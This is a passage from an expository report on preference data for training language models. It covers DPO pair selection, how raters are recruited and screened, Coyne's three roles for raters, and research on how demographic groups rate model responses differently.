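Choosing whichever source has better responses is a simpler rule that explains most of their results. Sun and colleagues had PairRM compare the model's own responses with UltraFeedback's and chose the source that won more often. In the three-model experiment, this picked the more effective source in eight of nine cases. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar split. Mistral-Base, which had not been instruction-tuned, improved more when trained on pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than when trained on its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already instruction-tuned, improved more when trained on their own pairs.

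The effect of on-policy data may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) argues that it mostly helps on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. This seems to conflict with Llama's large gains on AlpacaEval, where most requests have no single right answer.

Developers can combine responses from different sources. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) added on-policy rejected responses to a set of UltraFeedback pairs. With good chosen responses, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4%, and making 20% on-policy did no better. With poor chosen responses, the 10% mix raised the score only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

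### How much the gap matters

The same study separated the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of its distance from the rejected one. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT on different pairings. When the rejected response was always the worst, improving the chosen one from the second-lowest rank to the highest raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, replacing a good rejected response with the worst one raised the score only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

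In another test they kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average gap in reward from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in a weaker dataset added 0.8. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7 to 9 points. A large gap therefore seems to help mainly because developers usually create one by finding a better response to choose.

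Pan and colleagues explain this with a formula for the model that fits DPO's objective exactly:

new probability ∝ starting probability × (chosen share / rejected share)^(1/β)

A given response makes up some share of the chosen responses and some share of the rejected ones. If the two shares are equal, their ratio is one and the model learns nothing about that response. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, the new model reproduces the chosen responses, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect much better.

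With a smaller β, though, the formula lets the model go beyond its examples. Suppose 60% of chosen responses about the father suggest another way to get around after dark, as do 40% of rejected ones, and the model starts at 40%. The model's figure rises to 60% with β = 1, to 77% with β = 0.5, and to over 99.9% with β = 0.1, a common setting. Real training stops short of this exact solution, but a consistent difference between two mediocre sets of responses can in principle teach a model to do better than either. Lambert likewise notes that a model can learn from a comparison even if every response in it is wrong.

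Responses can also differ greatly in wording without differing much in quality. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on pairs with dissimilar text and compared them with models trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

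Very close pairs also have less reliable labels. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They suggest that some choices were arbitrary or made between nearly identical responses, although the reward model must also have been wrong in some cases.

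### Choosing pairs from four responses

These results can help a developer decide which pairs to train on, since a developer with several candidate responses rarely uses every possible pair. Take the three responses about the father's driving: A (a calm talk, lifts and an eye test), B (take away the keys) and C (ask whether his driving is unsafe, and point out that the decision is his). Add D, a single line telling the user to be firm. Suppose a reward model scores A at 1.0, C at 0.8, B at 0.15 and D at −2.5. A language model trained on these responses would then learn different things depending on how the developer selects the pairs.

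| Rule | Pairs | What they can teach | What they omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | Any one of six | Anything, but half the possible pairs include D | The other five comparisons |
| Best against worst | A over D | Detailed advice beats one line | B and C |
| Top two against bottom two | A and C, each over B and D | Also that taking the keys is worse than A or C | A against C |
| Most uncertain pair | A against C | Whether to persuade the father or question the plan | That D is poor |
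| Gap of about one | A over B | Persuasion beats confiscation | C and D |

Pairing the best response with the worst is popular because the label is unlikely to be wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose A over D 97% of the time. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents, uses the version that takes the two best and two worst attempts, and keeps a pair only if the preferred attempt scored higher. UltraFeedback and its successors pair the best response with a random lower-scoring one. Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Khaki in which this worked about as well as pairing best with worst, as Pan and colleagues' own results would suggest.

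Picking responses with extreme scores also selects for the scorer's mistakes, so part of A's high score may be luck. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and scoring errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of a response's apparent advantage is real on average. Picking the highest-scoring response from more samples raises the quality of the chosen response, but also selects for larger scoring errors.

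Uncertainty-based selection instead sends raters the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. Under Bradley–Terry, one rating gives p(1 − p) of information about the gap between two scores, where p is the predicted probability of choosing the first response. This is 0.248 for A against C, where p is 55%, and 0.028 for A against D, so a rating of A against C gives almost nine times as much information.

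A prediction near one half can mean that the reward model has seen too few similar responses, in which case more ratings will help. It can also mean that raters disagree, and then further ratings will still be split. Developers can look for the first case by training several reward models and finding pairs of responses on which the models disagree. Christiano and colleagues did this with simulated robots and games, and found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

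A developer can also create a quality gap without scoring anything, by taking the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. This approach, called delta learning, relies on a consistent difference between the two models, so the chosen response doesn't have to be excellent. If the stronger model wrote C and the weaker one wrote D, the pair would still teach the model being trained to give fuller answers. It would also teach that model to leave the decision to the father, whether or not any rater wanted that.

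### What benchmark scores leave open

The experiments on DPO data mostly measure benchmark performance. Sun and colleagues report AlpacaEval win rates, and Pan and colleagues add tests of general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and the ability to follow precise instructions. Djuhera and colleagues use 14 benchmarks, including two for writing code. None of these tests measures whether a model has become more religious, more cautious or more willing to tell people what to do.

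They also assume that responses have a single order of quality. That is reasonable for a sum or a piece of code, but the father and his worried child may disagree about whether B or C is better. If a reward model ranks the candidates before training, its ranking determines which pair the language model learns from, regardless of which response the father or the child prefers.

The finding that rejected responses hardly matter may not carry over to values either. Replacing a rejected response with a worse one may barely change a model's AlpacaEval score, but Bhatia and colleagues' results with DPO suggest that the model's opinions can shift if the replacement takes the opposite stance to the chosen response.

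If DPO behaves much like imitation, a model that learns from a stronger model's answers may also pick up its opinions, and the developer would not be able to tell from a higher benchmark score. Pan and colleagues tested how similar the two methods are by keeping the chosen responses fixed, drawing the rejected ones from the model being trained, and comparing DPO with simply imitating the chosen responses. The AlpacaEval scores were close, at 37.6% and 35.8% on UltraFeedback.

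## How raters are recruited and what their judgements are for

Developers have recruited raters in different ways. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, while Meta's Community Alignment dataset draws on 3,603 people in five countries. Which approach makes sense depends on whether the developer wants raters to reproduce its own opinions, supply information it lacks, or decide on the public's behalf.

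### Who rated for four datasets

The table compares InstructGPT, as Ouyang and colleagues describe it, with three public datasets. Anthropic collected one of them for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents the second, PRISM, and Zhang and colleagues present the third, Community Alignment. The total number of raters for Anthropic's dataset also comes from Zhang and colleagues.

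| | InstructGPT | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 | 115, including about 30 regulars | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | US for Mechanical Turk workers | 75 by birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Languages | Over 96% English | English | 99% English | 66% non-English (French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi) |
| Recruitment | Upwork, Scale AI | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | Prolific | A data-labelling platform |
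| Screening | Agreement with researchers, writing test | Spot-checks of writing | English-speaking adults | Training, attention tests, audits of explanations |
| People per prompt | Usually one | One | One | At least ten on 2,582 prompts |

Only 19 of the InstructGPT raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves, so the backgrounds of the rest are largely unknown. Anthropic's public data do not record which rater made which choice, so outsiders cannot check how much the raters differed.

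The number of raters can also be misleading, because some do far more of the work than others. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, or 4% each on average, while the average PRISM participant contributed 0.07% of that dataset. The way Anthropic paid its raters also affected how much they produced. Its regular raters came in similar numbers from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks. But the Mechanical Turk workers, whom Anthropic paid by the task, took on more work and hurried through it, producing over 80% of the regular raters' comparisons.

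### What a screening test selects

OpenAI tested people who applied to be raters for InstructGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to cause strong negative feelings, whether it was toxic, sexual or political. They also ranked responses to customers' prompts by quality. For both tasks, the researchers compared the applicants' answers with their own and looked for about 75% agreement, though this was not a strict cutoff. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers marked these answers out of seven. Finally, applicants said for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech.

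An applicant's agreement with the researchers depends partly on care, since someone who skims the responses will miss obvious errors, and partly on opinion. Suppose 60% of the test items have a clear answer, and reasonable people disagree about the other 40%. A careful applicant whose views differ from the researchers' matches them on 95% of the clear items and 40% of the disputed ones, or 73% overall. A less careful applicant who shares the researchers' views matches them on 80% of the clear items and 75% of the disputed ones, or 78% overall. If the pass mark is between those two scores, only the less careful applicant passes.

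Ouyang and colleagues have some evidence that their screening did not fit the model to preferences particular to the screened raters. They hired a second group through the same companies without the screening test, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. The unscreened raters also agreed with each other slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73%. This is reassuring about ordinary requests, on which InstructGPT was much better. It is weaker evidence about requests whose answers people dispute, because only 11% of the test prompts asked for opinionated content and fewer than 1% for a moral judgement.

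Anthropic chose raters by reading samples of their conversations with the model rather than by filtering on agreement. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges of the model's responses. When they later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which they call poor (choosing at random would give 50%).

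Their experience also shows a problem with filtering raters by agreement. When they had raters review each other's conversations, people who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Removing the low scorers would have removed some of the people producing the most demanding data.

Choosing raters by spot-checking their writing probably also selects for certain opinions, since it favours educated people who are fluent in English. Anthropic limited its Mechanical Turk recruitment to the United States after spot-checks suggested that international workers produced worse data, but it did not study this systematically.

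Raters are still commonly screened by agreement, and *RLHF Deciphered* lists agreement with other raters and with experts as the two standard criteria. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues instead had people audit the explanations that raters wrote for some of their choices. An auditor who reads these can more easily tell a careless rater from one with unusual views, as long as the auditor doesn't mark down reasons they dislike.

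### Three roles for a rater

Whether a developer should avoid selecting raters for their opinions depends on what it wants the ratings for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a model should behave.

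Response B advises the user whose father drives at night to take away his keys and report him if he objects. Suppose 100 raters consider whether an assistant should give this advice, and 60 say yes.

If the raters are extending the developer's judgement, the split means some of them have misunderstood what it wants. The developer should choose people likely to reproduce its own decisions, ask a question such as "Which best fits company policy?" and check the answers against its own staff's labels. One reliable rater per prompt is enough. If several disagree, the developer can take the majority answer and treat the rest as noise. It can also overrule all 100, because they were standing in for it.

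Raters who give evidence about facts are useful because they know something the developer does not. People who know the licensing system can judge whether reporting the father would lead to a driving test, and the question put to them should draw on that knowledge, for example by starting with "Given what you know". Agreement among such raters is a good sign, since they are all trying to find the same answer. A majority can also be more accurate than its members. If 11 raters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right about 75% of the time. A developer would be irrational to ignore these raters' answer because it disagreed with them.

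If the developer instead wants to know whether people in the community would find response B disrespectful to the father, it can ask a representative sample or people who are unusually good at judging public opinion. With a sample, the level of disagreement is part of what the developer is measuring. Recording a 60–40 split as a simple yes would discard that information, and removing raters who disagree with the majority would distort it.

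This use also requires more raters. If ten randomly chosen people split six to four, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, so a large majority of the public could hold either view. With 1,500 people, the margin is about 2.5 points. Most of the data in the table have only one rater per prompt, so they cannot show how opinion divides on it, although a model may still learn something from similar prompts.

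Raters with authority give the developer a reason to act even if it thinks they are wrong. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single contractor lacks this authority, so the group must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer must agree to accept its decisions. The question should make the consequences clear, such as "Should the assistant be able to give this advice?" Testing the raters against the developer's own labels would remove the independence that gives them authority. The 60–40 vote might then decide the answer, but whether a majority should decide is a question of fairness. Older drivers may deserve extra weight because they would bear the consequences.

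It is hard to see how raters can have authority over a developer that pays them, writes their instructions and decides how to use their answers. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then leave them alone, and that a developer could do the same. But the law often protects such agencies from interference, while a developer can usually replace its raters whenever it likes.

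### Mixing the roles

By these standards, InstructGPT's agreement test was mostly appropriate. Ouyang and colleagues say that they were aligning the model with their own preferences as well as the raters', without claiming that either group is the right source of preferences. Coyne classifies their project as extension. He classifies Anthropic's as evidence, because Bai and colleagues let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

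Coyne's main complaint is that developers often combine conflicting roles. For example, a developer might claim to represent the public while removing raters who disagree with it. Suppose the public supports allowing response B by 60% to 40%, but the developer opposes it. If the developer's screening test passes 90% of the applicants who share its view and 50% of those who don't, about 55% of the remaining raters will oppose allowing B, reversing the public's majority.

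If the developer then presents the result as the public's choice, Coyne calls this misattribution. He worries that such a developer would seem to share responsibility for harmful responses with the raters while keeping most of the control. With extension, it is at least clear who is responsible.

The conflicts he finds in published projects are much milder. OpenAI asked applicants which groups' sensitivities they could recognise, which suits raters who give evidence about those groups, but its agreement test suits raters who copy the researchers. Anthropic relied on its raters' own judgement but also discussed difficult cases with them on Slack, which may have brought their judgement closer to the company's.

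Coyne does not think either combination can be justified as a coherent mixture, but OpenAI's may be easier to defend than he allows. He accepts that designers can want their model to follow an outside standard, such as a community's view of what is offensive. Researchers with that aim have good reason to hire raters who understand communities the researchers don't. But they would then have to stop marking raters down for disagreeing with them about what is offensive.

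Vague instructions can also mix the roles within a single dataset. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater might judge this by company policy, another by her own view of harm, and a third by what her neighbours would think. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters often agree so little, but he does not test the idea. Raters who understood the instructions the same way could still disagree about the responses.

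Using several roles in one project is easier to defend if raters judge different qualities separately, as Coyne recommends. A developer could set the assistant's tone according to its own taste, ask experts whether a medicine dose is correct, survey the public about what is offensive, and let a representative group decide how the assistant should handle political controversies. It could screen the experts strictly without applying the same test to the public. For response B, people who know about road safety could judge whether taking the keys would prevent accidents, while a sample of the public judged whether it was respectful.

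The developer still has to combine these judgements into one reward. Suppose response B scores 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for respect, while response A, the calm talk, scores 0.6 and 0.8. B gets the higher reward only if safety has more than 62.5% of the weight. So whoever sets the weights decides which response wins, even if the developer had no influence over the separate scores. Coyne acknowledges this and points out that any single reward already contains such a weighting. He says developers can also ask which of the three roles should settle the weights, so a developer might set them itself or leave them to a representative group.

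### Diverse and representative pools

A diverse pool of raters includes many different kinds of people, while a representative pool includes them in roughly the same proportions as the population. A pool can be one without being the other. If 2% of a population uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 40 people has about a 45% chance of including no wheelchair users. Such a sample could still give a rough estimate of public opinion, but its raters might not notice advice that is useless or dangerous to someone in a wheelchair.

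How many raters to recruit from small groups depends on what their judgements are for. People often notice harms to themselves that others overlook, so a developer looking for evidence of harm should deliberately recruit extra raters from these groups. In a survey of public opinion or a binding vote, overrepresenting those groups would distort the result unless the developer gave each of their members less weight.

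The 19 InstructGPT raters who answered the survey were of ten nationalities, which is diverse for so small a group. But about nine in ten had a degree and none was 65 or older, so they did not resemble the population of any country.

PRISM aimed for both diversity and representativeness. Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through the company Prolific. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they used samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, which Prolific offered only for those two countries. Elsewhere, they ran 33 national studies and set quotas to give each region of the world a similar number of participants, so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate.

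Including similar numbers of people from each region made PRISM more diverse but not representative of the world, because the regions' populations differ greatly in size. Kirk and colleagues also found some skew in the samples they had matched to the census. Participants overall were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

Zhang and colleagues describe 2,215 of their Community Alignment raters as a balanced subset and avoid the word "representative". They balanced this group by age, gender and ethnicity, while their separate YouGov survey also accounted for education and region. Raters can closely match a population's demographics and still hold different opinions. In PRISM, 84% of participants had already used a language model by late 2023, either directly or through another product. They were probably more comfortable with the technology than other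 people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, and may have wanted different things from it.

### What developers have disclosed

Outsiders can tell which role raters played only if developers explain how they chose, instructed and checked them. OpenAI and Anthropic both published excerpts from their instructions in 2022. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the raters' countries, their pay ($28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education) and the main quality checks. Its public data also show which choices came from the same person, so other researchers can study how raters differ.

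Community Alignment is a research dataset, however, and the people who rate responses for Meta's commercial products may be quite different. Outsiders can't learn much about who the raters were from NVIDIA's list of data sources for Nemotron 3 Nano either, since it includes votes by visitors to Arena.

Without releasing any ratings, developers could report how many applicants failed screening and how their answers differed from those of applicants who passed. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's screening criteria in detail but report neither, so readers cannot tell how much the screening narrowed the range of opinions among raters.

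## What changes when different people do the rating

Different groups may rate the same responses differently, and models trained on each group's ratings may then behave differently. But different ratings don't guarantee different models, because preference training mostly uses how raters rank the responses.

Suppose older and younger raters score how respectful the two responses about the father who drives at night are, on a scale of one to five. Older raters give A, the calm talk, a 4 and B, taking his keys, a 2. Younger raters give them a 5 and a 3. The younger raters score both responses one point higher, but both groups prefer A by the same margin, so DPO would train a model the same way on either group's ratings. If the younger raters had instead given A a 2 and B a 4, the two groups' average scores would be identical, but DPO would train one model toward A and the other toward B.

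### Rating the same responses

Comparing groups of raters fairly requires drawing the responses they rate from the same pool. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and asked each to rate five responses drawn at random from a pool of 1,761. All the prompts concerned gender and came from collections used to test models for bias and harm. A small open model with no safety filter wrote the responses. To vary them, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. German participants read translations.

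Participants said how far they agreed that each response was toxic, stereotyped, helpful, emotionally aware, and sensitive and open. A regression then estimated the effect of each characteristic, such as gender or age, with the others held equal. These were the statistically significant differences:

| Quality | Group | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men | Women | 0.82 |
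| Stereotypical bias | Men | Women | 0.79 |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.27 |
| Emotional awareness | Black participants | White participants | 1.44 |
| Sensitivity and openness | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.28 |
| Sensitivity and openness | Black participants | White participants | 1.58 |
| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 0.59 |

In the first row, men's odds of agreeing that a response is toxic are 18% lower than women's, which Ali and colleagues describe as men rating responses 18% less toxic. If 30% of women agree that a response is toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 implies that about 26% of men do. If 30% of White participants call a response emotionally aware, an odds ratio of 1.44 implies that about 38% of Black participants do.

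The regressions included 70 such comparisons, and three or four would look significant by chance alone. But five of the seven differences in the table had p-values of 0.002 or less, so most of the seven are unlikely to be due to chance. Participants in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

People within each group also disagreed a great deal. When several people rated the same response, their ratings differed in about 85% of cases. This figure exaggerates the conflict a little, since it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different ratings. A better measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is zero when people agree no more than they would by chance and one when they agree perfectly. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 among both women and men, so a developer who hired only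 women would still get many conflicting ratings.

### How well demographics predict a judgement

If people within a group disagree this much, a rater's demographic profile may be little help in predicting their choices. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, tested this on three datasets in which several people judged whether each text was offensive. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same text, and in two of the datasets none explained more than 2.6%. Pairs of people agreed 63% to 71% of the time overall, and this rate differed by at most 3.1 percentage points between pairs from the same demographic group and pairs from different groups.

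Wang and colleagues also asked nine language models to predict individual judgements, with and without the rater's profile. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on offensive and inoffensive texts, so that guessing scores 50%. The models scored 58.7% without the profile and at most 58.9% with it. The profile slightly lowered accuracy in models the researchers had trained for the task.

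Profiles were more useful for predicting what share of a group would find a text offensive. The explanation is statistical. A person's judgement can be written as

judgement = general view of the text + demographic shift + personal remainder

The personal remainder covers everything about a rater that the profile leaves out, including temperament, experience and a lapse of attention. Predicting the average judgement of n people then has an expected squared error of

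error in the model's estimate + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of the personal remainder. For one person, that variance can be so large that it hides any benefit from knowing the profile. For a hundred people it shrinks to a hundredth of its size, and a small demographic shift becomes visible.

The toxicity ratings illustrate this. If 30% of women and 26% of men call a response toxic, a randomly chosen woman and man will sometimes disagree about it, and the woman will be the one who calls it toxic in only 55% of those disagreements. With a thousand women and a thousand men, the share who call it toxic would almost always be higher among the women.

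The profiles helped most in predicting the average of everyone who had judged a text, even though that average doesn't depend on which rater the model is asked about. With the nine prompted models, profiles and instructions to reason about them cut the mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.128. Wang and colleagues conclude that demographic information improves a model's estimate of the general view. The improvement may also have a simpler explanation. A model that sees only the text will tend to give the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, so its average will often be close to zero or one. Profiles can make its answers vary, which moves the average towards the middle and can reduce the error even if the model assigns the "yes" answers to the wrong people.

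Groups of raters may also differ consistently for reasons other than values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement about safety. Raters may misunderstand the task or do it badly, for example by judging the user's request when they should judge only the model's reply. The instructions may be ambiguous. Or raters may understand the task in the same way but disagree about what is harmful. Better training would help with mistakes and clearer wording with ambiguity, but a developer has to decide how to treat a difference in values.

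The emotional awareness ratings could contain all three. Participants read that the term means correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions. If an angry man complains about women, one rater might call a reply aware because it acknowledges his anger, while another might call it unaware because it feeds the anger. They may share every relevant value and differ only in how they read the definition. Differences in values and differences in interpretation are not always easy to separate, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who clarifies the definition has to decide which reading is better.

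Their own method tries to infer each rater's implicit rules from the labels alone. An embedding model marks which of 483 safety-relevant concepts, such as ammunition, are present in each text. A simple model for each rater then learns which concepts, or combinations of them, lead that rater to call a text unsafe. Every rater's model uses the same list of concepts, so researchers can compare the models directly.

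These models predicted the labels of language models acting as raters with more than 80% accuracy, and they recovered policy differences that the researchers had planted. In DICES, a dataset of human safety judgements about chatbot conversations, the method found systematic differences in which safety concerns demographic groups prioritise. Two groups could therefore call the same share of texts unsafe but object to different texts, and comparing their average ratings would not reveal this. But a rule that predicts someone's labels may not be the rule they follow, and this is harder to check with human raters than with models whose instructions the researchers control.

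### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then tested whether differences between groups carry over to trained models. They trained separate models on ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. They turned the ratings into pairs of better- and worse-rated responses and applied DPO to seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then gave each of the trained models' responses a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and marked it as emotionally aware or not.

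Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware responses 4.9 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings did so 4.6 points more often than models trained on Black participants' ratings. The effects were specific to the quality being rated. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

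The size of these effects depends on the comparison. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the gap between women's and men's ratings. The method of combining disagreeing ratings also made more difference than that gap. But training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by only 8.3 points, and the political and ethnic gaps were more than half that gain, although the group models were also trained on fewer ratings.

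The direction of the effects is harder to interpret than their size. Ali and colleagues describe higher scores for emotional awareness as improvements, but those scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard. Black and conservative participants were more likely to call responses emotionally aware, so they may see awareness in replies that GPT-4o-mini scores low. Two human experts checked its scores on 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time. This is some evidence that GPT-4o-mini matches those two experts, but not that it matches each group of raters. A more direct test would be to have Black and White participants compare the two models' responses without knowing which was which. This would show whether each group prefers the model trained on its own ratings or both prefer the same one.

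Some of the difference between models may also be due to chance in who took part. The 138 Black participants rated five responses each, so their models learned from at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The White participants in the comparison rated a different random selection of responses from the pool. Any two sets of 138 people, even from the same group, would produce somewhat different ratings and therefore somewhat different models.

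The statistical tests do not rule this out. They combine results from seven models, but all seven were trained on the same two sets of ratings. If most of the models differ in the same direction, the two sets probably do affect models differently, but the cause could still be the particular people in each set rather than their ethnicity. Splitting the White participants at random into two halves and training on each would show how large a gap arises by chance.

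A difference in rating scale alone cannot explain the gap, because DPO would have trained on nearly the same pairs if one group had rated every response higher. If the gap is a real effect of group membership, the groups must have ranked some responses differently. The regressions compare average ratings, so they cannot show which responses those were.

### When raters choose what to talk about

Ali's team chose the prompts, so they could compare groups on the same material, but all of it concerned gender. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM around questions that participants asked themselves, as people do in everyday use. They invited each participant to hold six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two about their values and two on a controversial topic. Up to four unnamed models answered the opening message. The participant scored each answer from 1 to 100, then continued the conversation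 with the highest-scoring model.

Kirk and colleagues used these scores to rank 21 models, and the ranking changed with which participants they included and with the type of conversation. They also simulated a developer who picks whichever model a sample of participants likes best. They then measured the welfare of different groups, defined as how highly a group's members had rated the chosen model or how often they had picked it. Each group's welfare depended on which participants the developer had sampled.

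A larger sample of raters reduces the chance of picking a poor model by bad luck. But if the raters all come from one part of the population, even a large sample may lead to picking a model that other people dislike.

Participants in PRISM chose different topics, so differences in how groups rated models may not simply reflect which models each group prefers. Women and non-binary participants brought up gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often than men did, and people in the United States asked about abortion more often than people in almost every other region.

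Differences in what raters talk about can reverse the ranking of two models even if all the raters have the same tastes. Imagine that they all give model X 80 points for advice about travel but only 40 for its evasive replies about abortion, and give model Y 60 points for both. X averages 72 points, ahead of Y, in a group that spends 20% of its conversations on abortion and the rest on travel, but falls behind Y with an average of 56 if abortion's share rises to 60%.

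Whether a developer should remove the effect of topic depends on what the ranking is for. A developer that wants to know which model will please users in Brazil should let Brazilians ask what they normally ask, because their choice of topics is part of how they will use the model. A developer that wants to know whether Brazilians and Americans have different standards for a good answer about abortion has to show both groups the same answers.

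### What seven datasets have in common

Developers often train on several preference datasets at once, and their raters can be very different people. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares seven such datasets using a method that identifies what raters favour without needing hypotheses in advance.

The method first converts both responses in a pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes data with only a few features at a time, then learns 32 features that capture how the pairs in a dataset differ. About four of them apply to each pair on average. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 more pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match the feature well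 enough. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

Until its last step, the method uses only the responses, not the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues call the features it finds before then measurable preferences, because they are the differences between responses that raters could express a view on. Expressed preferences are the features that predict raters' choices.

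PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about their values, so they are good examples of which preferences a dataset can measure. In PRISM, responses on topics such as abortion differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote varied responses together, and these differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

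The features only partly explain why raters chose as they did. Across the datasets, predictions based on them improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a trained reward model did. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers and conversations in languages other than English. Still, the expressed preferences differ strikingly. The last column of this table shows how many percentage points a response's predicted win rate changes when it has more of the feature than its rival does.

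| Dataset | Who chose | Who wrote the responses | Some expressed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Users voting on comments | Other Reddit users | Definitive answer +8, informal language +7 |
| Arena | Visitors comparing chatbots | Many models | Headings, lists and bold text +19, refusing the request −31 |
| Anthropic's dataset | Paid raters | Anthropic's models | Engaging with violent or illegal requests −14, expressing uncertainty −14 |
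| PRISM | Paid participants | 21 models | Neutral, formal tone +9, declining to give opinions on controversial topics −14 |
| Community Alignment | Paid raters | One model | Actionable steps +17, emphasis on sustainability −34 |

Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same set of features. A feature's effect on Reddit and Arena was often the opposite of its effect in the three paid datasets. A flippant joke made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely to win in Anthropic's dataset. An informal tone helped on Arena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature in the set.

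### Why the datasets do not isolate the raters

The split between volunteers and paid raters suggests that the two kinds of people want different things, or that payment makes people more serious. The datasets cannot settle this, because they differ in much more than who chose. Movva and colleagues express the probability of any record in a preference dataset as a product of three terms:

P(prompt) × P(responses given the prompt) × P(choice given the prompt and responses)

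Raters make the judgments, and many of them also write the prompts. The developer usually controls the responses they compare. The same person could reasonably vote for a joke on Reddit and against one in Anthropic's dataset, because the Reddit joke is a person's comment among other people's comments, where readers may be looking for entertainment, while the other comes from a chatbot that is supposed to be helping.

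A rating depends on the instructions and the interface as well as the rater's taste. The instructions may mention safety or ask only which response is better. A Reddit user presses an arrow beside a comment, while a PRISM participant moves a slider for each of up to four answers.

An expressed preference can be misleading. Raters in Community Alignment strongly disfavoured responses that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. When one user wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event, for example, raters chose a response that suggested a tuxedo over one that emphasised renting clothes and buying second-hand. A reward model might still learn that people dislike any mention of the environment, and apply this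 to questions where the environment matters.

Comparisons within one dataset avoid some of these problems. In Community Alignment, the researchers estimated how much each feature's effect varied between raters. Raters differed by far the most over formatting. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Raters' political views also predicted how they reacted to cultural or spiritual reflections, and their country predicted how they reacted to cautious advice that respects authority.

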